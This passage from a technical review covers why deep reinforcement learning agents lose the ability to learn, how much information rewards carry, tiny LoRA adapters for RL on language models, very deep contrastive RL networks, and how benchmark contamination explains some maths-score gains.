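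When Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed recordings of Atari play, the number of directions in which the network's 512 features varied, called their rank, often fell to between 20 and 100. Four times as much data didn't prevent this, and more updates lowered the rank further. Performance generally fell along with the rank. In a small grid world where the researchers could calculate the true values, the features also became steadily worse at representing those values.

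To find the cause, they restarted the network from random parameters in each round of fitting, and the rank still collapsed. It didn't collapse when the network learned from observed returns, so bootstrapping appears to be responsible. A possible explanation from their mathematical analysis is that, when training stops early, each round reproduces weak patterns in the targets less completely than strong ones, and the result becomes part of the next round's targets. If each round keeps 99% of one pattern and 80% of another, ten rounds leave 90% of the first and 11% of the second.

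A network with few active directions has the opposite problem from one that memorises. It can't distinguish states well, so it struggles to memorise a value for each one.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual units. They scored unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units by its average activation relative to the layer's average:

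$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. In a layer whose four units have average activations of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02, the last has a score of 0.02 and is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$.

The number of dormant units rose steadily in DQN agents, including in games with frequent rewards. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant units fell over time when the researchers kept the labels fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled them. It also rose when agents learned from fixed recordings, but not when the agents' targets were fixed too. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changes in the data the agent collects.

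Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them didn't affect the agent's score. But the remaining network was worse at learning. Sokar and colleagues trained an agent with many dormant units to match the outputs of a better one, and trained a freshly initialised network on the same task. The fresh network kept improving while the old one got worse. This is a loss of target-fitting capacity, because the old network failed to fit the training targets themselves.

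One remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. ReDo reduced the number of dormant units and let agents benefit from more updates per step of play, whereas without it the extra updates made their performance collapse.

### Damage from early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that too much training on early data can permanently damage an agent's ability to learn. They used SAC to train an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They updated the agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience, then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after nearly a million further steps.

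The researchers also tested whether a bad agent fails because it collects bad data. They took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh parameters. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the problem was the old network's ability to learn from them.

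This suggests a simple remedy of resetting the last few layers, or the whole network if it is small, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. With resets, SAC's average score on a set of robot tasks rose from 501 to 656, and the score of DrQ, which controls the same robots from images, rose from 569 to 762. Discarding the stored experience at each reset was very harmful.

Nikishin and colleagues describe the primacy bias as overfitting to early experience. It differs from memorising training levels because the agent fails even in its training environment. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the field has since moved from the idea of early overfitting towards more specific, measurable causes, such as dead neurons, growing weights and falling feature rank.

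Early training can also harm generalisation without making it harder to fit the training data. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes over the data. They altered the data during the first 1,000 passes and gradually restored them, so that the last 1,500 passes used the correct, complete dataset:

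| Early training data | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small but growing share of the images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The training errors are almost identical, while the test error rises by as much as 8.6 percentage points. The network's earlier training caused this difference, although the results look like memorisation. When the researchers trained a fresh network to reproduce a damaged network's answers on the training images, the fresh network generalised as well as one trained only on correct data. If an agent memorises because it has too few training levels, a fresh network wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

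Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. In a second experiment, they trained networks on altered data and then on the correct data. They measured how useful the features learned from the altered data were by training only a new final layer on top of them. Features that supported a test accuracy of about 30% did little lasting harm, but those that supported about 60% clearly worsened final generalisation. If dead neurons were the main cause, the near-useless features should have done lasting harm too.

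The same researchers then developed ITER, which periodically trains a fresh network to copy the agent and replaces the old network with the copy. They tested it on six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, choosing games where generalisation had room to improve. ITER improved PPO's average return on new levels. In one game, Climber, the return rose on new levels but not on training levels, as the explanation based on old features predicts.

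### Poor exploration and noisy updates

Poor exploration is the usual explanation for failure in Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from, however responsive its network is. But agents trained with InFeR improved without a better exploration method, which shows that exploration isn't the whole explanation. InFeR may still affect exploration indirectly. When all values are close to zero, tiny differences between them decide which action looks best, so keeping the features active could change where the agent goes before it finds any reward.

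Lyle sees exploration and features as two ways to improve the same feedback loop. Better exploration produces more rewards to learn from, and a more responsive network makes better use of them, which improves the agent's behaviour. Exchanging stored experience, as Nikishin and colleagues did, would help separate the two effects. If a collapsed network and a fresh one were trained on the same experience, rewards included, and only the fresh one improved, poor exploration couldn't explain the difference. Fedus and colleagues did something close to this in Montezuma's Revenge, where a second agent with its own network got past the point where the first was stuck. They attributed the plateau to interference between different parts of the game.

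An agent can also stop improving while its network is still able to learn. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found this in some PPO agents. PPO alternates between running its current policy in many copies of the environment and updating the policy several times on the resulting data. These data are a sample, so the loss is a noisy estimate of what would improve the policy. If the policy changes too much in each round, the noise keeps it from improving.

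The researchers compare this with the simple problem of minimising $x^\top x$ over 50 dimensions when each gradient contains random noise. The solution is zero. With their noise level, $x$ keeps fluctuating at a typical distance of 0.5 from the solution when the step size is 0.1, and 0.15 when it is 0.01. Taking more steps of the same size doesn't bring $x$ any closer.

Beukman and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots with 512 different bodies. Agents whose policy could change a lot in each round eventually stopped improving. When the researchers restricted these changes in a stuck agent, it started improving immediately and eventually did as well as agents trained under the restriction from the start. The stuck network therefore hadn't lost its capacity to learn. Loosening the restriction on a successful agent lowered its performance to the level where the others had stalled.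 Adjusting the optimiser's learning rate couldn't compensate for policy changes that were too large.

Running more copies of the environment in parallel reduces the noise and the effective size of each change. In Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks, agents with the standard settings stopped improving within ten billion steps. With more than a million parallel copies, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps. But the analysis covers only tasks with dense rewards, so it isn't another explanation for feature collapse in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

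### Restoring the ability to learn

Recent research treats the failure to fit new data and the failure to generalise from them as separate problems. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) studied the failure to generalise. They suggest that grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen data long after a network has memorised its training data, happens when the network replaces features that only allowed it to memorise. They also suggest that the same process could replace outdated features left over from earlier training.

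Whether a network replaces its features depends partly on the size of each update relative to its weights. If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's output unchanged, the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent is

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

When the weights double in size, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter, or to half with optimisers such as Adam. A network whose weights keep growing therefore changes more and more slowly, even if none of its units are dormant.

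The researchers controlled the size of the weights and raised the learning rate at chosen moments. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. It memorised those pairs almost immediately. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it generalise to the remaining pairs, even after hundreds of thousands of updates at a lower rate, but raising it to 0.001 did not. In another experiment, they trained image networks first on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. When the researchers raised the learning rate again for the second stage, these networks reached the same test accuracy as networks trained on the full dataset from the start.

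The results for agents were mixed. For Rainbow agents with few updates per step of play, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate often led to about the same final score as lowering it once. With more frequent updates, the method improved DQN in several Atari games but made it unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Raising and lowering the rate only during the first 40 million frames, then keeping it low, gave large and more consistent improvements. These experiments tested agents in the games they had trained on, so they show that the method can improve learning but don't measure performance on new levels.

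In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents in Kinetix and tested them on new tasks. The curricula chose training levels according to how the agent was doing, so a network that learned badly could also receive less suitable levels. In the most complex setting, poor performance came with growing weights and falling effective rank, and the agents' value estimates became worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed.

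The researchers then limited the size of the weights and trained the value estimate by classification instead of regression. These changes improved performance under three curricula and on hand-designed tasks the agents had never seen. In the most complex setting, limiting the weights alone produced most of the improvement. When training in the simplest setting continued from two to five billion steps, the unmodified agent's return fell, while the modified agent's kept rising.

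Effective rank was a poor guide to which agents did best. In the two simpler settings, the modified agents finished with higher returns but a lower effective rank than the ordinary ones. This is compatible with Lyle and colleagues' conclusion, because an agent may need a certain number of active features to learn but not benefit from more. Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that growing weights or falling rank directly cause poor performance.

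Increasing the number of parallel environments to 2,048 while keeping the total amount of play fixed improved performance, but 4,096 brought little further gain. The changes to the network's training still helped with both 128 and 2,048 environments. Noisy updates and a deteriorating network can therefore both limit the same agent's performance, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

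## How much information rewards carry and how much capacity they need

Before an agent receives its first reward, its network can lose features that it will need later. Rewards also carry very little information. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how much an agent can learn from them, and therefore on how many levels it could memorise from reward alone.

### The most that a success-or-failure reward can teach

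Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and its only feedback is a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average information in one such reward is its entropy, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, its reward carries 1 bit, the maximum. With $p = 0.01$, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is unexpected, but a failure carries only 0.014 bits, and the average is about 0.08. Over $k$ attempts the rewards carry at most $k \times H(p)$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the average per attempt, so 100 attempts provide up to 100 bits with $p = 0.5$ and about 8 with $p = 0.01$. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only about 0.08 bits per attempt.

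The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the learner sees the correct answer. If the learner had given that answer a probability of $p$, seeing it provides $-\log_2 p$ bits:

| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from a success-or-failure reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

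The last row corresponds to an untrained language model guessing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a language model gains about 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word) during most of its ordinary training on text. A 10,000-token text therefore provides about 30,000 bits, while one reward at the end of a solution of the same length provides at most one bit.

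A policy-gradient update can't extract more from a reward than the reward contains. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, derives this from the form of the update. For an episode with moves $\tau$, the update is

$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the episode went than expected. The agent can calculate the gradient term without knowing anything about the reward function $R$, so only $A$ carries information about it:

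$$I(G;\, R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits learned about one quantity by observing another. With a success-or-failure reward and a fixed baseline, $A$ takes only two values, and $H(A)$ equals $H(p)$. If the agent never succeeds, $A$ never varies and the update carries no information.

### Memorising moves or learning a shared rule

An agent might have to make ten correct moves in each level, with four options per move, and earn a reward only if all ten are right. Storing the moves for one level takes 20 bits, so 10,000 levels need 200,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that GPT-style models can hold, about 56,000 parameters would be enough, which is a small network for deep reinforcement learning.

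Finding the moves is much harder than storing them. A random agent gets all ten moves right about once in a million tries ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). That one success carries the full 20 bits, but the average is about 0.00002 bits per try. Finding a correct sequence for each of the 10,000 levels would take roughly 100 billion moves, while a standard Procgen run lasts 25 million steps.

Now suppose that one rule, such as "go to the yellow object", works in every level, and that the agent has 16 candidate rules. Storing the right one takes 4 bits, however many levels there are. An agent that picks a rule at random succeeds once in 16 tries and gains 0.34 bits per try, and attempts in every level provide evidence about the same 4 bits. But a new network has to construct the candidate rules itself, and this calculation leaves out what that requires.

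The bound also allows plenty of memorisation when an agent repeatedly sees the same few levels. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues' agents with 100 training levels played each one about 20,000 times, so the rewards could carry up to 20,000 bits about each level. Listing 1,000 moves, the most an episode allows, takes only about 3,900 bits with 15 options per move. With 16,000 training levels, the limit falls to 125 bits per level, enough to list 32 moves.

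This fits the small generalisation gap at 16,000 levels but doesn't fully explain it. The agents solved most levels, and at a success rate of 98% a reward carries only 0.14 bits, so they received much less information than the limit. But an agent that has learned general skills needs to memorise only the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits than memorising a complete list of moves.

### What the bound leaves out

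Agents can learn from more than rewards. A TD target also depends on the next state, so a value network trained on such targets learns about how the environment works. Some agents also learn to predict their observations, which can provide many bits at every step. Thinking Machines therefore limits the estimate of about one bit per episode to policy-gradient methods.

The bound also doesn't determine how large a network must be to use the information. Telling an agent which of the ten digits earns a reward takes 3.3 bits, but recognising that digit in a picture takes a network with many weights. An untrained agent has to learn both which digit is rewarded and how to recognise it, while a network that can already recognise digits needs only the 3.3 bits. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to pretrained language models to test how little a network needs when it already has the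 relevant abilities.

### Training 13 parameters

A pretrained language model has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token. Researchers often improve its solutions to maths problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each correct final answer. GRPO then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average. An alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions token by token.

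Both methods can work without changing the original weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

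Thinking Machines used the information bound to predict that very small adapters would suffice for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and with well-chosen learning rates it performed as well as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, which Thinking Machines attributes to a lack of capacity.

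Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits a matrix into directions of different strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the $r$ strongest directions, with $r = 2$ in the main experiments. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r \times r$ matrix, and training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Even with one number per matrix, a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer would need 560 numbers, so TinyLoRA also lets many matrices share the same numbers, down to a single trainable parameter for the whole model.

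The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems, and tested it on separate problems from the same source. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and used the best. The untrained model's accuracy was 76%:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
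| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Each of the 13 parameters takes 16 bits, so the whole difference between the original model and the one that scored 91% fits in 208 bits. That isn't enough to store the answers to 7,500 problems, so the improvement can't come from memorising them during this training. The model made 90,000 attempts, with four solutions per problem in each of three passes over the data, so the rewards carried far more information than the adapter could hold.

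Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity because a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers keep appearing with rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out over many attempts. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the supervised runs used solutions the model hadn't written. The researchers acknowledge that training on the model's own solutions might give different results.

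Thirteen parameters are too few to store a knowledge of arithmetic, so the model must already have had it. The paper suggests that training mainly changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. All the experiments used maths problems.

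In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) made four comparisons between a Qwen model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The two models ranked different tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's top token was almost always among the original model's top five, and ranked about second on average. Most of these were positions where the original model had been uncertain about the next token.

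When the researchers replaced the original model's token with the trained model's at each of these positions, accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. This was almost guaranteed, because replacing every token on which the two models disagree reproduces the trained model's output. Two other results are more informative. Random replacements didn't help, and a rank-32 adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model could learn to imitate the trained model from only 100 problems.

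### How much an adapter can store

An adapter that needs little capacity for a task may still have room to memorise. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this room with random data. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 options, so that a sequence contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If a model gives sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the number of memorised bits is

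$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

A model that has learned nothing about a sequence gives it a probability of at most about $2^{-704}$, for a score of zero. One that predicts it with certainty scores 704. The main measurements used a small language model with 2.2 million parameters:

| Trained part | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,215,000 | 3.95 |
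| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Adapters therefore store about 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. The amount depends on which layers they are in as well as on their size. Adapters in feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly equal size in attention layers, which combine information from several positions. All the figures were still rising slowly when training stopped.

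Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights. At first the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to produce confident predictions. After they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, it stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than an adapter on a pretrained model with the same change. Pretraining doesn't increase how much random data an adapter can store, so extra storage can't explain why 13 parameters were enough on GSM8K.

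### Planted secrets

The same study then compared how much the adapter stores under supervised fine-tuning and under GRPO. The task was to read a field from a personnel record in the prompt, which requires no memorisation. The researchers added questions to the training examples about secret codes that appeared in none of the prompts. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, could answer these only if the adapter had stored the codes. In supervised fine-tuning, the code was the target text. In GRPO, the model made eight guesses each time a question came up and earned a reward if one was right.

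Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none of the information in either, although both methods reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary questions.

GRPO failed because the model almost never guessed a secret correctly. Before training, it gave a two-digit code a probability of about 0.2% on average. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, it made 1,536 guesses over three passes, so about three should have been right. The actual number ranged from 0 to 10. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. The more often it guessed a code correctly, the more likely that code became, but no code became more likely than it would be if the model picked two-digit numbers at random. The measure counts only increases above that level.

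GRPO does store answers that the model often produces. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO each raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples and GRPO stored about 57, both less than a tenth of a bit per example. Tan and colleagues tested one model and one adapter on two artificial tasks, so the roughly three-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere.

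This dependence on guessing helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues' maze agents could memorise random rewards with a policy-gradient method. A maze has only a few objects, and a wandering agent soon touches one and finds out whether it is harmful. Each random sign takes one bit and is easy to discover, whereas a long sequence of moves with a reward only at the end is hard to guess, like an eight-digit code.

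### When a higher rank made training collapse

If rewards need so little capacity, a larger adapter might seem wasteful but harmless. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen 3 8B by GRPO on 5,399 very hard maths problems, keeping all settings the same except the adapter's rank:

| Rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
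| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

The rank-1 result supports the idea that the rewards require little capacity. But the collapse at rank 128 can't be due to the number of parameters alone, because training all 8 billion weights gave 77.3%. Doubling the batch size made the rank-64 adapter collapse too, to 8.7%, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same result. The rank-256 adapter still collapsed when given more attempts per problem.

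Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at high rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. They didn't tune these settings separately for each rank, so a rank-128 adapter might work with different ones. They also tested two adapters with a different mathematical structure, which reached 84.0% in one run but averaged 74.4% and 75.1% over three. Training all the weights averaged 73.2%, and results for the same method typically varied by 8 to 11 points.

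Llama 3.1 8B and another model stayed below 4% on the same problems with every adapter. Kazakov and Javat suspect a link with the amount of pretraining. A simpler possibility, based on the information bound, is that these models solved so few problems that they learned almost nothing from the rewards.

A low rank isn't always enough either. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters for up to 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Rank-8 adapters learned little. Rank-256 adapters helped some models, the best of which improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on a set of competition problems, but made two models that already had extensive maths training worse.

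Storage was probably not the problem at rank 8. By Tan and colleagues' count, a rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has 1.15 million parameters, so a rank-8 adapter on the same layers has about 9 million. One pass over the 7,000 training problems, with eight attempts at each, provides at most 56,000 bits. The limit was more likely how far the adapter could move in fewer than 300 updates, which is a matter of target-fitting capacity. Neither study contradicts the information bound, because the bound applies only to how much information the rewards contain and doesn't determine whether training with a given adapter will succeed.

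### Learning to see as well as to act

The openly speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning takes so many more attempts in Atari games than in language models because an agent learning a game from scratch has no pretrained knowledge. A few bits about the right task are enough to adjust what a pretrained model already knows, whereas a new network has to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen.

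Several experiments have separated perceiving from deciding, and the deciding part was very small. In *World Models* (2018), an agent learned to drive a simulated car. One network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers, and another learned to predict how those numbers would change. Both learned from recordings of random driving, without using rewards. A simple controller then turned their outputs into driving commands, and only this part learned from rewards:

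| Part of the agent | Parameters | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Image compression | 4,348,547 | Observations |
| Prediction | 422,368 | Observations |
| Controller | 867 | Rewards |

*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) took a similar approach. A separate procedure learned to describe the screen, and tiny networks produced by simulated evolution chose the actions. On a set of Atari games, they scored comparably to deep networks about a hundred times larger.

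In a simple game, an agent may not need to learn perception. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent for Pong whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. After 200 million steps, it played at expert level with only three active neurons in the first layer after the convolutional ones. Two neurons mainly helped to choose between moving up, moving down and staying put. The third mainly tracked how well the game was going, and without it the agent's score dropped from 19.4 to 7.4. Each neuron has a separate weight for every feature it receives, so the three together have many more than three parameters.

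The essay also claims that larger networks didn't help older agents because the rewards contained too little information to fill them. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the robot tasks of Nauman and colleagues, value networks with suitable normalisation kept improving as they grew to about 5 million parameters, even though the rewards stayed the same. A shortage of information may still limit how much an agent gains from extra size. One way to test that is to give a large network more to learn from at every step.

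### Networks with 1,000 layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, did this with an objective that doesn't depend on rewards. Their simulated robots had to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. The critic learned to recognise which states the agent reached later in the same episode. This is a contrastive objective, because the critic has to tell a true future state apart from false ones.

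One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible goal. The closer together the two lists are, the higher the score $f(s, a, g)$. For each example $i$, the true goal $g_i$ is a later state from the same episode, and the other goals come from different episodes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{f(s_i, a_i, g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_i, a_i, g_j)}}$$

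If four candidates have equal scores, the true goal has a probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the true goal's score is 2 points higher than the others, its probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has to reach.

Picking one state out of $K$ candidates provides up to $\log_2 K$ bits, or 9 bits when $K = 512$. The agent gets an example of this kind at every step, even if it never reaches the assigned goal, whereas an agent that learns only from a success-or-failure reward gets at most one bit per episode.

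Earlier agents for such tasks typically had about four layers. Wang and colleagues tried up to 64 layers in all ten tasks and up to 1,024 in the hardest, using residual connections and layer normalisation to keep training stable. Deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high as four-layer ones in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as high in some tasks with a humanoid robot. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal, so the four-layer networks in those humanoid tasks must have scored 20 or less.

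Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. This critical depth was 8 layers in one large maze and 64 in a maze for the humanoid, where scores rose again at 256 and 1,024 layers. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to get over a wall in its way. In the 1,024-layer runs, the critic had 1,024 layers but the policy network had 512, because deeper policy networks became unstable at the start of training.

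Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. In the three tasks where the researchers compared them, networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of up to 2,048 units, which have far more parameters.

A deeper network could do better because it learns more from the same experience or because it explores better and so collects more useful experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let one agent collect all the data and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when a deep agent collected the data, but both did badly when a shallow agent collected it. Depth therefore helped in both ways, and extra capacity couldn't make up for poor exploration.

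The training objective seems essential to the benefit from depth. In the same tasks, three TD methods gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse. Rewards may carry too little information to train a deep network. Another possible explanation is that the contrastive loss treats learning as classification, which the researchers suggest may be more stable than predicting values by regression. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. Depth also brought little benefit when contrastive agents learned from fixed datasets, so a richer objective isn't sufficient by itself.

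Wang and colleagues also tested whether deeper networks generalise to new combinations of start and goal. In a U-shaped maze, they trained agents only on pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested them on pairs farther apart. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. Those with 16 layers did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the most distant goal, at the other end of the U. The deeper networks had apparently learned to combine short routes into longer ones. However, all the training and test pairs came from the same maze, so the result doesn't show how these agents would do in a new one.

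## Memorised answers and transfer in language models trained by reinforcement learning

An agent that starts from random weights can only memorise what it encounters in its own training, so testing it on held-out levels is enough to detect memorisation. A language model is trained on a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and that text may include the test problems and their answers. Reinforcement learning can then raise the test score by making memorised answers easier to retrieve, even if the test problems are kept out of the reinforcement-learning data.

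### Random rewards that raised test scores

The GRPO experiments on maths problems use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. Some researchers replaced this check with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on the more recent problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

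Unlike the fixed random rewards in the mazes, these rewards cannot be memorised, because a new coin flip decides the reward for every solution. They also contain no information about the right answers, so the model must have improved by making better use of something it already had.

### Problems the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, a problem known as data contamination. To test this, they gave models only the first part of each problem and had them continue it. The answer to one MATH-500 problem is the number of ways to write $2^{24}$ as a positive whole number raised to a whole-number power above 1. Given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama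 produced a different question.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of the incomplete LiveMathBench problems. Being good at maths doesn't enable a model to guess the missing part of a question, so this is strong evidence of memorisation.

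But contamination doesn't explain why the model scored lower before training if it already had the answers. The prompt format was part of the reason. Qwen's base models did much worse when the researchers put each problem in the standard chat format, which these models had not learned to use. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a return to the score the model could already reach without that format.

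Wu and colleagues then built a test set that no model could have seen. RandomCalculation consists of randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, made from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would rarely earn a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for an answer $a$ when the correct value was $b$:

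$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems with five steps, or 700 with ten, and tested on 300 others of the same length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

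Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their new test set removes contamination, but it also replaces varied word problems with long decimal calculations, which the model may be worse at. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

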